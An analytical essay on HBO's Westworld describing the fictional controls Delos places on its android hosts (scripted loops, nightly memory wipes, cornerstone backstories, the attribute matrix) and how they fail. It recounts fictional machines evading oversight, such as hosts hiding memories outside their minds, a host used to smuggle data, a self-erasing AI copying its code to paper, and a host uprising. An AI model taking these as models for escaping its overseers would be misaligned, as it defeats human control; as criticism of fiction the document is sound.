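# How Delos controls its android hosts in HBO's Westworld, and how the controls fail

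## The series, the park and its androids

*Westworld* is an American science-fiction television series about a theme park full of androids. Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy created it for the cable network HBO, which aired 36 episodes over four seasons between October 2, 2016 and August 14, 2022. The series adapts a 1973 film of the same name, written and directed by the novelist Michael Crichton. Average viewership fell from 1.8 million in the first season to 0.3 million in the fourth. Nolan and Joy had planned a fifth season, but HBO cancelled the series in November 2022, so the story has no proper ending.

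The plot depends heavily on secrets, and everything from here on gives them away, including which of the characters are human.

### The park

In the 2050s, the company Delos runs a group of parks for rich adults. Westworld, the best known of them, copies the American frontier of old Western films. Delos calls its paying visitors guests and its androids hosts. The hosts play ranchers, sheriffs, outlaws and prostitutes; they look and bleed like people, and they do not know that they are in a park. Guests can befriend them, join their adventures, sleep with them or shoot them. Staff collect the damaged hosts, repair them underground, wipe their memories and send them back out. Delos maintains that nobody gets hurt, because a machine cannot feel pain. A day in the park costs $40,000, according to *'Westworld' Creators Jonathan Nolan And Lisa Joy*, a 2016 SlashFilm interview.

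The park lies on an island in the South China Sea, although SF Encyclopedia's *Westworld*, a long critical entry on the series, puts it in the American desert, as the Utah filming locations suggest. The same entry explains that hosts cannot understand that their world is a game, a rule the park's illusion depends on. When a guest mentions the real world, hosts stiffen and fall back on stock behaviour.

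Delos keeps the hosts obedient with several overlapping controls. Each host repeats a loop, a scripted course of events, and has its memory wiped between repetitions. It can improvise within limits to respond to a guest before it returns to the script. Its personality rests on a cornerstone, an often painful memory from its backstory. A core drive gives it a basic goal that the rest of its behaviour serves. Staff raise or lower traits such as loyalty and aggression on a tablet display called the attribute matrix. A harm ban in the programming is meant to stop hosts from injuring people. The Good Samaritan reflex makes a host step in when a guest is in danger. A spoken freeze command, such as "freeze all motor functions", stops a host where it stands. In analysis mode, a host is passive and answers staff questions out of character.

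The first episode opens with one of these question sessions, and NPR's *'Westworld' Creators Explore The 'Dark Thrills' Of The Digital Age* (2016) includes a transcript of it. The park's head of programming wakes a host named Dolores, tells her she can lose her accent, and asks where she is. She answers that she is in a dream and is terrified. He tells her she has nothing to fear as long as she answers his questions correctly. Then he asks whether she has ever questioned the nature of her reality, and she says no.

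### Who is who

Robert Ford (Anthony Hopkins) and his partner, Arnold Weber, invented the hosts. Ford still directs the park and has nearly total control over it. Arnold died more than thirty years before the main story. He had tried to make the hosts conscious, with Dolores as his test case, and he came to think that using them as entertainment was wrong whether or not he had succeeded. Just before the park was due to open, he instructed Dolores to kill the other hosts, then him, then herself. He hoped the scandal would prevent the opening, but the park opened anyway.

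Bernard Lowe (Jeffrey Wright) runs the programming division and questions Dolores in that first scene. He is also a host, though he does not know it for most of the first season. Ford built him in Arnold's likeness after Arnold's death, and "Bernard Lowe" is an anagram of "Arnold Weber". This matters for the controls because the employee who judges whether a host is safe to go back to work is himself a host under Ford's command. Ford even uses him to murder an inconvenient colleague.

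Elsie Hughes (Shannon Woodward) is a younger programmer in Bernard's division who tracks down odd behaviour in the hosts. Ashley Stubbs (Luke Hemsworth) is head of security, responsible for guests' safety. The end of the second season reveals that he is a host.

Dolores Abernathy (Evan Rachel Wood), the oldest host still working in the park, plays a rancher's daughter. Teddy Flood (James Marsden) plays a gunfighter who keeps returning to the frontier town of Sweetwater to find her. Maeve Millay (Thandiwe Newton), the madam of the Sweetwater saloon, has intrusive memories of an earlier role in which she had a small daughter. Clementine Pennyfeather (Angela Sarafyan) works for Maeve as a prostitute until Delos decommissions her and gives her part to another host.

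The most important guest is the Man in Black (Ed Harris), who has been coming to the park for thirty years and is very cruel to the hosts. He believes the game has a deeper level that he can find. SlashFilm's *Find Out What 'Westworld' Lets Jonah Nolan Do* reports that Nolan described him as the expert-level player at a press panel before the premiere. The first season also follows a shy young visitor named William (Jimmi Simpson), and reveals late on that he is the Man in Black three decades earlier.

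### What goes wrong

The trouble starts with the reveries, a software update by Ford that lets hosts draw on traces of memories that staff had erased. Only some hosts receive the update before problems appear.

In the first episode, a host sheriff malfunctions in front of guests and a host bandit turns on his own gang. Dolores's father, a host named Peter Abernathy, finds a photograph of the outside world that a guest dropped, and it unhinges him. He whispers a line from *Romeo and Juliet* to Dolores, "These violent delights have violent ends", and Delos puts him into storage and gives his role to a replacement. SF Encyclopedia interprets the line as a switch that prevents any host who hears it from sinking back into full amnesia. This is a critic's interpretation, but it fits what happens next, since Dolores repeats the line to Maeve and both begin to wake up.

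At the end of the first season, Dolores shoots Ford in the head in front of an audience of guests and investors. In the second, the hosts rise up and massacre guests while a Delos security force tries to retake the park. In the third, a handful of escaped hosts live among people outside, where an artificial intelligence called Rehoboam predicts and steers human lives much as Delos steered its hosts. In the fourth, a host rules the world, a virus has made most people obey her, and humans act out storylines written for them, as hosts once did in the park. The series therefore shows most of Delos's own controls in its first two seasons.

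### The film of 1973

Crichton's film has the same park, but its robots have hardly any of this machinery in their heads. On the *Westworld* page of his official website, Crichton traced the idea to two visits. At the Kennedy Space Center he saw astronauts training to make even their heartbeats predictable, and at Disneyland he saw a mechanical Abraham Lincoln stand up every fifteen minutes to deliver the Gettysburg Address. He thought the line between people and machines was blurring, and he wanted to see what would happen if he blurred it further.

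His resort, also called Delos, offers a Western, a medieval and a Roman world for $1,000 a day. To help protect guests, the guns have heat sensors that let them work against cold robots but not warm humans, according to Westworld Wiki, a fan-written encyclopedia, and a film summary from Washington State University.

Then a fault spreads from robot to robot. In a scene that KQED (2018) quotes, one staff member sees "an analogy to an infectious disease process", and a colleague cannot believe in "a disease of machinery". KQED points out that to a modern ear they are plainly describing a computer virus, an idea that was very strange in 1973. Computers designed some of the robots, and nobody at the resort fully understands how they work. When the technicians try to turn the robots off, they shut down the power to the whole resort and suffocate in their sealed rooms, according to the SF Encyclopedia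 entry on the film. The robots keep going on reserve power. Crichton later said that the film was as much about the staff's discussion of whether to close the resort as about the robot gunslinger whom everyone remembers.

Nobody causes the film's disaster on purpose. This may be the film's biggest difference from the series, in which Ford, who has full access, deliberately adds the reveries to the hosts and wants them to get free. When one of the park's controls fails on screen, it may have been weak, or somebody with the right permissions may have changed it.

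The series also moves the safeguard on guns from the weapon to the bullet. Nolan said at the press panel that he and Joy thought guests would want a more visceral experience. Guests who are shot with the park's "simmunitions" feel an impact and a sting. When SlashFilm asked about guests stabbing each other, Nolan said he imagined that they would sign a fairly comprehensive waiver. A waiver would not stop a host with a knife, so only the host's programming protects guests from that.

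### What Nolan and Joy said they were doing

The decision to tell the story from the hosts' side came from the producer J. J. Abrams, who had talked with Crichton about a remake some twenty years earlier. In *Violence and empathy in "Westworld"* (McFarland, 2016), Nolan says he and Joy wanted a story "from the perspective of an emergent AI", a creature that does not realise the joke is on it. He had in mind a cartoon about the background characters of a fantasy video game. One of them has a slightly weird feeling about the human player, who saves the game and slaughters everybody. When the game resets, the character is standing there again with the same feeling.

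Joy expected viewers to side with the guests by default. She told Entertainment Weekly that audiences have a "human-centric bias" that the writers had to shake (cited in Refinery29, 2016). Her conversations suggested she was right. Some people she liked shrugged at scenes she had written as tragedy, reasoning that staff would wipe the hosts' memories and return the hosts to the park the next day.

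During editing, Nolan and Joy used visual effects to make the actors seem a little less human, for instance by slowing their eye movements and responses. Nolan told NPR that if they went slightly too far, "you literally stop caring about the characters," so they held back. That was sensible for a drama, but it weakens any argument that starts from how alive Dolores or Maeve looks, because the faces belong to human actors and the filmmakers adjusted them with the audience's sympathy in mind.

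Both creators were worried about real artificial intelligence, though not about a robot revolt. Nolan told SlashFilm in 2016 that the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had gone public with their concerns partly because companies were developing AI behind closed doors. He also blamed his own industry, film and television, for making AI look like a dystopian nightmare thirty years away, when he expected it to arrive sooner and more quietly. He thought people might create sentient AI without noticing, or might keep redefining sentience so that no machine ever qualified.

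Two years later, in WBUR's *The Popularity Of 'Westworld' Points To Our Anxiety About AI*, an interviewer asked Nolan whether AI would develop as it does in the series. He replied, "No, not at all", and called the show a flight of fancy and a parable. Social media troubled him; he described it as a dress rehearsal for AI that society had failed badly, with no government agency in charge of monitoring it. Joy thought that an intelligence without a body could do more damage than a beguiling android, because people would trust it with their data. Her comments on hubris apply more directly to the hosts. She said inventors assume they will always be able to control what they create, and she was not sure anyone should rely on that.

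Neither of them published a rulebook in these interviews. Joy told SlashFilm that the world has "an underlying rule set", which the episodes seldom state because viewers are meant to work it out alongside the hosts. She said this in 2016, with three seasons still to come, so she could not vouch for everything that appeared later. Besides the scenes and the creators' interviews, sources for the rules include HBO's promotional websites, which describe the park from Delos's point of view, and the deductions of critics and fans. These sources do not always agree, and a fan's deduction carries less weight than a scene. Joy did say that the writers mapped the hosts' loops in detail, for minor characters as well as major ones.

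## How a host's day is scripted in loops

A host's loop is its part in one or more narratives. A narrative is a storyline, such as a hunt for an outlaw or a saloon robbery, that involves many hosts and any guests who join in. Lee Sizemore (Simon Quarterman), whose department writes the narratives, says in the first episode that the park sells a hundred interconnected ones. The writers can also give the same narrative to different hosts. The television scholar Florent Favard points out in *The maze wasn't made for you* that Sizemore confesses in the second season to copying storylines from Westworld into Shogun World, a Delos park set in Edo-period Japan.

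Hosts have limited freedom to improvise, and in two scenes they surprise people with material that Delos supplied. In the fourth episode, Dolores talks to Bernard about her murdered parents so movingly that he asks whether his staff wrote the words. She answers that they did in part, and IMDb quotes her explanation: "I adapted it from a scripted dialogue about love." Two episodes later, a technician, Felix Lutz (Leonardo Nam), shows Maeve a tablet on which her dialogue tree, a branching chart of her lines, unfolds as she speaks, and she freezes.

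### Dolores's day

The first episode shows Dolores's day several times, and Fandom's *The Original*, a fan-written account, describes it scene by scene. She wakes, goes downstairs and tells her father, who is in his rocking chair on the porch, that she is going out to paint. In Sweetwater she buys supplies, and as she packs them into her saddlebag, a can of condensed milk falls and rolls away. Teddy, who has just arrived by train, hands it back to her. They ride out to a ridge above her father's cattle and talk about the Judas steer, which the rest of the herd follows. It is dark when they reach the ranch. Two bandits, Rebus and Walter, have killed her parents, and Teddy shoots them both. Then the Man in Black appears, kills Teddy and drags Dolores into the barn to rape her.

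Next morning she wakes in her bed again, and Teddy wakes on the train.

The episode later shows the work staff do between one day and the next. After another bloody day, Elsie walks through Sweetwater in period costume and puts the grieving Dolores to sleep with a spoken phrase. Staff cart the hosts back to headquarters, where Stubbs questions Dolores and a programmer wipes her memory. Stubbs remarks that staff have repaired her so many times that she is practically brand new. Then she goes back to her bed. A different host, who used to tend bar at the saloon, now sits on the porch and speaks her father's lines, and she answers him exactly as she answered the old one.

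Guests can change a host's day at many points. On the second morning Teddy takes the same walk through town. The same cowboy bumps into him, and he again declines the same sheriff's invitation to join a posse, but this time a guest couple overhears and signs up. In the saloon Clementine gives him a line she will soon repeat to the Man in Black, who silences her with a raised hand. Then Clarence, a guest who remembers Teddy from an earlier visit, takes him away to guide a group of friends, so Teddy never crosses the street to Dolores. She drops her can anyway, and the Man in Black picks it up. She takes it from him calmly, unaware that he attacked her the last time they met. He tells her he has other plans that evening, so she rides off to paint by the river, where she shows a visiting family's little boy how to feed a horse.

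The can Dolores drops gives whoever is nearest a reason to approach her. In the second episode the young William returns it to her. His scenes take place about thirty years before the main story, so she must have been dropping cans for that long. Teddy may be there partly to pick it up when no guest does. Just before shooting Teddy, the Man in Black gives him a nastier explanation, that his job is to lose because winning means nothing without a loser.

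Other parts of the script depend on a guest's choice. Rebus and Walter are supposed to turn on each other only if a guest takes them on a storyline called High Sierra, and then Walter always dies. In their master's thesis, *These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends*, Donnerborg and Vukotic (2019) write that a host's loop depends on its occupation and restarts at the end of the day if the host has not interacted with a guest. But Dolores meets the Man in Black on both of these days and starts again anyway. A loop seems to restart unless a guest keeps the host busy, as William does when he takes Dolores travelling.

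### Why Delos wants its hosts in loops

Loops entertain guests, but they also run when no guests are around. In the third episode, as Kathryn Trammell recounts in *Westworld – The Stray*, Teddy escorts Dolores home, they hear shots, and she watches her family and Teddy die, all as scripted. No guest takes part. The critic Genevieve Valentine notices how long the series lingers on this one-day tragedy, far from the tourist traps. Delos has some commercial reason to keep the loops running, since a guest might ride up at any time, but it also runs them to control the hosts.

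Because the hosts follow loops, staff know roughly what everybody will do. Bernard estimates that a tenth of the hosts have received the reveries, and Sizemore puts that at about 200, so the park must have around 2,000 hosts, alongside 1,400 guests. When Theresa Cullen (Sidse Babett Knudsen), who is responsible for safety, orders the updated hosts in for inspection, Sizemore can bring a saloon robbery forward by a week and make it twice as bloody, which gives staff an excuse to haul away the bodies. The plan works, although a guest shoots the outlaw in the neck when he has barely begun the grand new speech Sizemore wrote for him.

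In *Authors, Texts, and Shifts in Meaning* (2016), Alasdair Stuart, who writes tabletop role-playing games, compares Ford to a games master and the guests to typical players. A games master prepares a story, but the players usually disrupt it by going somewhere the plot doesn't lead. A human games master can invent a new plot on the spot, whereas a host has to get back to the old one. Delos therefore has to allow some flexibility, and Theresa's rule is that hosts stay in their loops with minor deviations.

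A script also gives the control room something to check a host against. In the fourth episode, according to Maddy and Teresa in *Westworld Recap*, staff notice that Dolores has made a "big deviation from her loop". Later a man finds her in a town and tells her that her father must be waiting for her. When she refuses to go, he takes her roughly by the arm, but he leaves after William steps in and says she is with him. The first season cuts between two periods without warning, so the alert and William's intervention may be thirty years apart. Even so, the scene shows a serious weakness in the check. The park is designed to let guests lead hosts off their loops, so a host that has wandered off alone looks legitimate as soon as a guest vouches for it.

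Staff also can't see everything by watching where a host goes. In "The Stray", Dolores finds a gun wrapped in linen in her drawer and remembers the Man in Black raping her, but she puts the gun back and rides into town as usual, so her morning would have looked ordinary to staff in the control room.

### Why the wipe has to be complete

Most importantly, the loop stops hosts from learning, which works only if every trace of the previous days is erased from their memory. The Man in Black can attack Dolores one night and hand her a can of milk the next day because she doesn't remember the attack. If she remembered even a week of her lo ​op, she would know when the bandits were coming and could warn her parents or stay in town.

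Bernard explains to Elsie that staff purge the hosts' memories at the end of every loop but never overwrite them, so the reveries can still draw on them. Memories from much earlier roles can return. Peter Abernathy had played Dolores's father for ten years when he broke down, and before that he was a sheriff. Earlier still he was the Professor, the leader of a desert cult in a horror narrative called The Dinner Party, who liked to quote Shakespeare, John Donne and Gertrude Stein. When Ford questions him after the breakdown, Peter answers with lines from Shakespeare and Stein, which Bernard identifies as fragments of Peter's earlier roles.

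TV Fanatic's *Westworld Season 1 Episode 1 Review* (2016) argues that the wipes could never have been complete, because hosts that improvise from experience need memories to draw on, and their improvisations should grow over time. But Dolores built her speech on grief, in her answer to Bernard, from a scripted speech about love. This suggests that a host could improvise for years from a fixed set of written lines without remembering a single guest. The objection does apply to the reveries, because Ford designed those gestures to draw on the host's own past.

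Erasing a host's mind would not be enough anyway, because the objects around it can still reveal what Delos wants hidden. Delos partly understands this. After Peter's breakdown, staff search the ranch and bag the photograph that upset him, but they miss other things. In the fourth episode, Maeve draws one of the masked workers who collect dead hosts, lifts a floorboard to hide the picture, and finds several identical drawings she doesn't remember making. She also remembers being shot in the abdomen but has no scar, so she has the outlaw Hector cut her open, and there is a bullet inside. A technician had closed the wound without removing it.

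Nolan had already written about a machine that preserves its memory outside itself in his earlier series *Person of Interest*. As Favard describes, a powerful computer called the Machine has been programmed by its creator to erase itself every midnight. The Machine acquires a company under a false identity and pays people to copy its code onto paper and type it back in the next day. Maeve preserves some of her memories in a similar way, by making pencil drawings and hiding them under a loose floorboard.

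Ford defends the wipe as a kindness. According to Katherine's recap of "The Stray", he tells Bernard that taking away the hosts' memories every night is the greatest gift he and his staff give them, and Bernard replies that some of them are remembering. Ford's argument has some merit, given what guests do to hosts. But Delos causes most of the suffering it makes the hosts forget, and the forgetting lets guests hurt them again the next day.

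### The woodcutter who walked off

"The Stray", the third episode of the first season, shows how much trouble one missing host can cause. Elsie gets an alert that a host has left his loop, and she and Stubbs go into the park to find him. They first reach his campsite, where the remaining hosts are trading insults around an unlit fire. The hosts have been arguing about firewood for days, The Nerd Stash reports. Only the missing host is allowed to use the axe, so the others cannot chop wood for the fire, and their story cannot continue until it is lit.

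Accounts of the scene differ slightly on why the others cannot take over. The Nerd Stash attributes it to programming, since none of them knows how to pick up the axe, while Trammell says they lack authorisation. Trammell adds that Delos had just restricted which hosts could handle weapons, after the bloodshed in Sweetwater, and that the axe counted as a weapon. If so, a safety measure left a whole camp depending on one host, evidently because nobody had considered that people in the Old West used axes for firewood.

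Removing a single host can stall a storyline if no other host can take over its job. The woodcutter was the only host at the campsite with permission to chop wood, so the others were stuck without him. Dolores's father was easy to replace because a bartender could learn his lines. Sizemore missed this difference in the first episode, when he assured Theresa that the story adjusts if staff pull one character and that only pulling 200 at once would be a disaster.

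The woodcutter's fault then endangers the people trying to fix it. Elsie freezes the campsite, and she and Stubbs search his tent, where they find small carvings with markings that she takes for the constellation Orion. (Bernard later points out that Orion's belt has three stars and the carvings show four.) Stubbs tracks the woodcutter with surveillance images. That night Elsie finds him stuck at the bottom of a ravine and puts him in sleep mode, and Stubbs climbs down with a bone saw to take his head back for examination. The woodcutter wakes while Stubbs is sawing, knocks him out and climbs the rock face towards Elsie, who tries to put him back to sleep and fails. He lifts a boulder over his head, then smashes it into his own skull.

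The episode does not explain why he turns the boulder on himself. A reviewer at Frame Rated plausibly guesses that a core part of his programming stopped him from murdering Elsie and drove him to suicide instead. The cause of his wandering is also uncertain at this stage. Theresa takes the inquiry from Elsie and gives it to her own team, and by the sixth episode Elsie and Bernard are looking into possible sabotage.

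Changing one host's script can alter another host's loop, even when every host does as it is told. In the same episode, Ford gives Teddy a new backstory with an enemy named Wyatt. The next day the sheriff rides up with news of Wyatt, and Teddy follows him at once, leaving Dolores to go home alone to the bandits.

### Hosts as characters in a game

Video games have had characters like these for decades. They are called non-player characters because the computer controls them, and a typical one is a shopkeeper who greets every customer with the same three sentences. In *These Violent Delights*, the game designer Emily Short considers the hosts as characters of this kind. Their scripts remind her of a structure called branch and bottleneck, in which the story divides according to what players do and then returns to a fixed event. For example, an outlaw who comes to town dies whether somebody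 shoots him there or he escapes with a stolen safe and fights with other bandits. She also sees signs of stories that repair themselves, because the writers have defined some roles so loosely that it hardly matters which character fills them, though the roles at the campsite were evidently not written this way.

Short is less impressed by what the series leaves out. A real designer would have to track what each guest knows, since guests walk in and out of each other's scenes and tell each other the plot. Someone would also have to help shy guests out of situations they dislike and keep the story from dragging for beginners. Short concedes that the series is not really about these problems, and it would be odd to fault a drama for leaving them out.

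Short's complaint about cleaning is harder to dismiss. For Dolores's day to start afresh, the town must be restored too, and Short wonders who replaces the windows, fills the bullet holes and washes away the blood, and how long the park has to stand idle while they do it. A reader commented on her essay that the hosts might do the housework themselves as part of their routines. Perhaps they could sweep up the glass, but they could hardly be trusted to remove evidence that their world is fake. Maeve's drawings survived because nobody else removed them either.

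Short also thinks the hosts' personalities sound mostly hard-coded, meaning that people wrote the scripts and the rules for using them. She contrasts this with the AI of the time, whose most impressive results came from processing huge amounts of data. Short's view fits Maeve's dialogue tree, whose branches Felix can show her because her lines come from a chart.

Favard finds the same structure in television. Characters in old episodic series began each week's adventure much as they had begun the last, while characters in modern serials carry their injuries and grudges from one season to another. He compares the hosts to episodic characters who are suddenly put into a long-running serial, because they regain their memories and, with them, the pain of thirty years. At first, viewers know more than the hosts do. By the third time Dolores walks out onto the porch, viewers know her lines and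 can tell that the man in the chair is the wrong man, which she cannot.

The hosts' repeated days also resemble *Groundhog Day*, the 1993 comedy about a weatherman who relives the same day until he becomes a better person. The weatherman remembers each repetition, so he can learn the piano and predict what everybody in town will say. The hosts start out like the townspeople, who don't remember. Those who become self-aware repeat a much worse day than his, but like him they remember the earlier repetitions.

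### Do people live in loops too?

In the first season, Ford tells Bernard that human beings also live in loops and rarely question them. The show gives some evidence for this. The Man in Black has spent his holidays in the same park for thirty years. Sylvester tells his colleague Felix, who repairs hosts, that Felix is a butcher and will never be anything else, and that personality testing should have weeded him out as an embryo. If the outside world sorts people this way, Felix's role was chosen for him too.

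Ford is right that people are often predictable, but the hosts' position is different because another party forces them to repeat themselves and then erases their memory of doing so. Nobody sends a man to grab Felix by the arm if he takes a new route home. When he makes a mistake while teaching himself to program on a bird, he can remember what he did and try something different the next day. People remember their habits, so they can get better at them or get sick of them and stop. Dolores can do neither while the memory wipe works.

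William, a guest, falls in love with Dolores, a host, and loses her. When he finds her again, she is back in her loop and smiles at him as she would at any stranger. Both have kept returning to the same places ever since. Dolores still greets him the same way every morning, but he remembers all of it, and it has made him cruel.

Dolores makes this argument before Ford does. In the opening interview, when she is asked whether she ever notices repetitions in her world, she says, "All lives have routine. Mine's no different." The answer is sensible, and it is also very convenient for Delos, whose staff write her lines. In the final season, a host puts humans into loops, but she needs a virus to keep them there.

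## Backstories, core drives and personality sliders

A loop fixes what a host does, but guests would soon lose interest in a gunfighter who chased an outlaw every day for no reason. Delos staff therefore write each host a backstory that gives it a motive, and they set the strength of its personality traits on a tablet.

### Cornerstones and core drives

A cornerstone is a memory, such as Bernard's memory of his son dying. A core drive is a goal, such as Stubbs's task of protecting hosts. A host may well have both, because a painful memory tends to leave it wanting something, such as revenge.

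In "The Stray", while looking for the missing woodcutter with Stubbs, Elsie tells him that backstories do more than amuse guests. "They anchor the host. It's their cornerstone," she says, as quoted in Uproxx's *‘Westworld’ And The Lynchpin To Understanding The Bernard-Is-A-Host Theory*. Staff build the rest of the host's identity around that cornerstone, layer by layer.

MovieWeb describes the cornerstone as a defining memory that all hosts receive, but Teddy apparently went years without much of one. Doux Reviews (2016) notes that he had only a vague guilt about his past. When he left Dolores, he used to say he had some reckoning to do, but he had no particular enemy.

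Wyatt, the enemy Ford gives him in "The Stray", fills that gap. Teddy now remembers Wyatt as his sergeant and friend in the army, according to AceShowbiz. Maddy and Teresa add that Wyatt went on an expedition against Native Americans and came back claiming to hear the voice of God. The memory gives Teddy a goal, which Ford calls a "final drive" in Uproxx's account. Teddy must kill Wyatt before he can go away with Dolores. The search ends in an ambush, and Teddy dies. While Wyatt is alive, Teddy has his own reason to stay in the park, so nobody needs to forbid him to leave.

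Teddy's new memory also changes how he behaves. Three episodes later, in "The Adversary", he and the Man in Black walk into an army camp in stolen uniforms. A soldier recognises Teddy as one of the men who attacked an outpost at Escalante, and the soldiers tie both men up. Teddy frees his hands, reaches a Gatling gun and kills the whole camp. He tells the surprised Man in Black, "You don't know me at all," according to the blogger Wyrd Smythe's notes on the episode. Snark Squad's *The Adversary* treats the killing as a clear result of his altered backstory. If that is right, staff could make him far more violent without changing his aggression setting.

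Like Teddy, Armistice, an outlaw with a snake tattooed over her body, acquired a backstory involving Wyatt. She tells the Man in Black that Wyatt slaughtered her home town and that she survived by playing dead in her mother's blood. *How 'Westworld' Plays With Our Attraction to Trauma Stories* (Valentine, 2016) notes that this was not her story in her earlier appearances. Valentine thinks Ford gave Armistice the trauma to give her something to do and to make her more interesting to guests. The change also lets Ford direct several hosts at once, because Teddy and Armistice now both have reason to hunt Wyatt despite their different jobs. FilmBook describes Ford adding his new storyline to the existing ones piece by piece, extending the pasts and personalities of the hosts involved.

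Ford tells Teddy, correctly, that the story about Wyatt is partly true. Arnold merged a character called Wyatt with Dolores before he had her kill the other hosts, and Teddy helped her. Ford turned Teddy's part in the killings into a false memory of what another man did, and Teddy cannot tell how much of it is true.

The show doesn't depict any such memory for Stubbs's core drive. At the end of the second season, he speaks to Dolores as she escapes in a copy of the body of Charlotte Hale, the executive director of the Delos board. He tells her that Ford hired him and was very clear about whom he should be loyal to, and that she might call this his core drive. Then he lets her leave. The A.V. Club notes that the third season confirms his drive is to protect other hosts. Bernard later rewrites it so that Stubbs protects him.

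### Bernard's dead son

Bernard believes that he and his former wife, Lauren, had a son named Charlie, who died. In "The Stray", he tells her that he doesn't forget and that the memory is always there. Well before the series revealed that Bernard was a host, Uproxx took this backstory as evidence that he was one, reasoning that viewers knew the backstories of several hosts but of no other employee. The guess was right, but the argument was weak, because many human characters in television dramas have lost a child.

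In the eighth episode, "Trace Decay", Ford tells Bernard that Lauren and Charlie were only part of his backstory, according to Westworld Wiki's *Bernard Lowe*. Bernard never had a child, but Ford's partner Arnold had a son who died, and Ford put that loss into Bernard, the copy of Arnold. Bernard demands to know why, saying that only a monster would force that memory onto someone. He also asks why he himself keeps returning to it, then works out the answer in a line quoted by TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices: "It's my cornerstone, isn't it?"

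The memory makes Bernard convincing as a man, and it also gives Ford a way to influence him when he becomes difficult. Ford warns him not to repeat Arnold's mistake and, when Bernard asks why he would, mentions Charlie's death. He brings Charlie up again in "The Adversary", after Bernard discovers a family of unregistered hosts in a closed part of the park. Arnold made them as a gift for Ford, who has kept them running in secret. When Bernard is troubled by this, Ford asks him to allow a small connection to his past, and asks whether Bernard wouldn't want to see his son again if he could.

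Bernard leaves without pressing the matter, but the effect wears off quickly. Later in the episode he goes to Theresa's room and starts telling her what he found. He stops only because Elsie phones to say that Theresa has been smuggling data out of the park.

That call also partly explains the woodcutter's behaviour. Theresa had been using him to send data to a satellite, so he is a poor example of a cornerstone going wrong. Uproxx had suggested that something in his backstory drew him up the mountain and drove him mad when he could not fulfil it.

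### Maeve's daughter

Delos rarely discards a host's personality when it gives the host a new role. In "The Adversary", Maeve believes she has run the Mariposa, the saloon in Sweetwater, for ten years and that she lived in New Orleans before that. Felix tells her she has been there for one year. He explains that staff give hosts new roles all the time and make only a few changes, because the core personality takes "thousands of hours to build".

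This saves Delos a lot of work, but it means the madam of the Mariposa is largely the same host who used to live on a homestead with a little girl. In "Chestnut", the second episode, she remembers playing with her daughter, then running from an attack and firing a shotgun at the Man in Black, who comes at her with a knife. Four episodes later, Felix shows her around the floors where Delos designs its hosts, and she sees a promotional film that includes shots of her with the girl.

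By this time Maeve knows that staff wrote the relationship, but she still loves her daughter and wants her back, although another host now plays the girl's mother. She spends much of the second season looking for her. At the end she finds her and lets her go, so that the child can run through a doorway into a refuge for hosts. Tor.com's *Westworld Season 2 Finale, “The Passenger”* (2018) calls this moment bittersweet and Maeve selfless. The series doesn't make clear whether Delos ever labelled the girl as Maeve's cornerstone or protecting her as a core drive.

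The same thing happens to Akecheta, a host in the Ghost Nation, the park's most feared Native American tribe. According to TV Tropes, he recognises Kohana, his wife in an earlier role, at a meeting with another tribe.

Delos can hardly avoid this risk by writing weaker attachments, because strong ones make scenes work better for guests. Guests would not believe in a mother only mildly concerned about her child, and the Man in Black's attack would have meant less to him if Maeve had not tried so hard to save her daughter. But a stronger attachment can also cause more trouble if the host remembers it in another role.

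In an essay on trauma in the series, Keith Clavin and Christopher La Casse argue that the traumatic cornerstones are supposed to keep hosts controllable and productive, but that the same pain pushes hosts to break out of their loops as they remember more. They go further and conclude that the cornerstones' purpose was always to free the hosts.

That may describe what Ford wanted by the end, but it doesn't fit Elsie, who talks about cornerstones as a normal part of building a host and has no plan to free anybody. The essay also relies mainly on Dolores, and many of the memories that disturb her are of things that happened to her in the park, such as the massacre Arnold ordered. Staff tried to erase those memories, which were not written to anchor her. Maeve's case is mixed, since Delos scripted her love for her daughter but the Man in Black really attacked them.

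### The attribute matrix

The attribute matrix appears on the tablet as a spider-web chart with a trait at the end of each thread. The first group contains twenty traits. Westworld Wiki gives the scale as 1 to 20 but says it may start at 0, because a trait set at 1 on screen doesn't seem to sit at the bottom. Jezebel's *How Would You Modify Your Own Westworld Host Personality?* uses a scale of 0 to 20 and invites readers to score themselves.

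These are the traits that matter most for controlling a host, with their meanings as Westworld Wiki explains them:

| Trait | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Bulk apperception | Overall intelligence |
| Loyalty | Staying faithful to a person or principle |
| Meekness | Giving way to a challenge or threat |
| Aggression | Attacking, as opposed to defending |
| Self-preservation | Protecting oneself ahead of others |
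| Candor | Speaking honestly and without holding back |
| Curiosity | Seeking out new experiences and knowledge |
| Empathy | Identifying with what others think and feel |
| Cruelty | Causing needless pain or harm |

The remaining eleven are vivacity, coordination, humility, patience, decisiveness, imagination, tenacity, courage, sensuality, charm and humor.

The chart does not include pain sensitivity, which has a separate vertical slider. In the season finale, Maeve takes Felix's tablet and uses this slider to lower the pain sensitivity of two other hosts, Hector and Armistice. The chart also leaves out paranoia, although staff can change it, and Jezebel infers that there must be more settings than this first group.

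The Independent's *What is ‘bulk apperception’?* traces the philosophical term "apperception" to Descartes and Kant, and quotes a 1942 dictionary that defines it as absorbing new experience into what remains of the old. The article suggests that Maeve may raise the setting to hold on to her past, though on screen she seems to want only to be cleverer. The old meaning suits the hosts well. If intelligence consists of understanding new things through past ones, a host whose memory Delos wipes every night can't do much with a high score, but Maeve can because she has started to remember.

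The scores also show that Delos uses the matrix mainly to fit hosts to their roles. /Film's *Westworld Bits* examined a screenshot of Maeve's original settings and found high scores for tenacity, charm and sensuality, and low ones for meekness, humility and cruelty. These traits suit a woman who runs a saloon for armed, drunk men, but they are less suitable for a machine that Delos wants to keep obedient, because a host with little meekness is unlikely to back down when a technician challenges her.

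### How staff normally use it

"Chestnut" shows the settings in everyday use. Maeve tells a guest that in her dreams she can be as good or as bad as she feels like. Then she remembers raiders killing people around her, stares into space, and loses the customer.

Staff respond by doubling Maeve's aggression. TVmaze's *Chestnut Recap* first says that Elsie made this change, then later credits programmers in the narrative department. The second version is probably right, because Westworld Wiki also names the narrative department and Fandom says Elsie found the increase during a routine check. Maeve then comes on too strongly to a female guest and shoves her against a post, and the woman leaves. A controller tells Maeve that her performance is still declining. Staff plan to decommission her in the morning and give Clementine her job.

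Elsie saves Maeve by turning her aggression back down and raising two other settings, perception and emotional acuity, so that she will be better at noticing what a guest wants. The next time Maeve describes her dream, the guest is spellbound, and she sets him up with Clementine.

Elsie has improved Maeve's results with guests, but she has not dealt with the reason they fell, which is that Maeve was remembering things. Elsie tells her assistant that humans would be in trouble if hosts remembered what guests did to them, then puts Maeve back to work. Delos was measuring how well Maeve sold sex, so nobody had much reason to look further once her results recovered.

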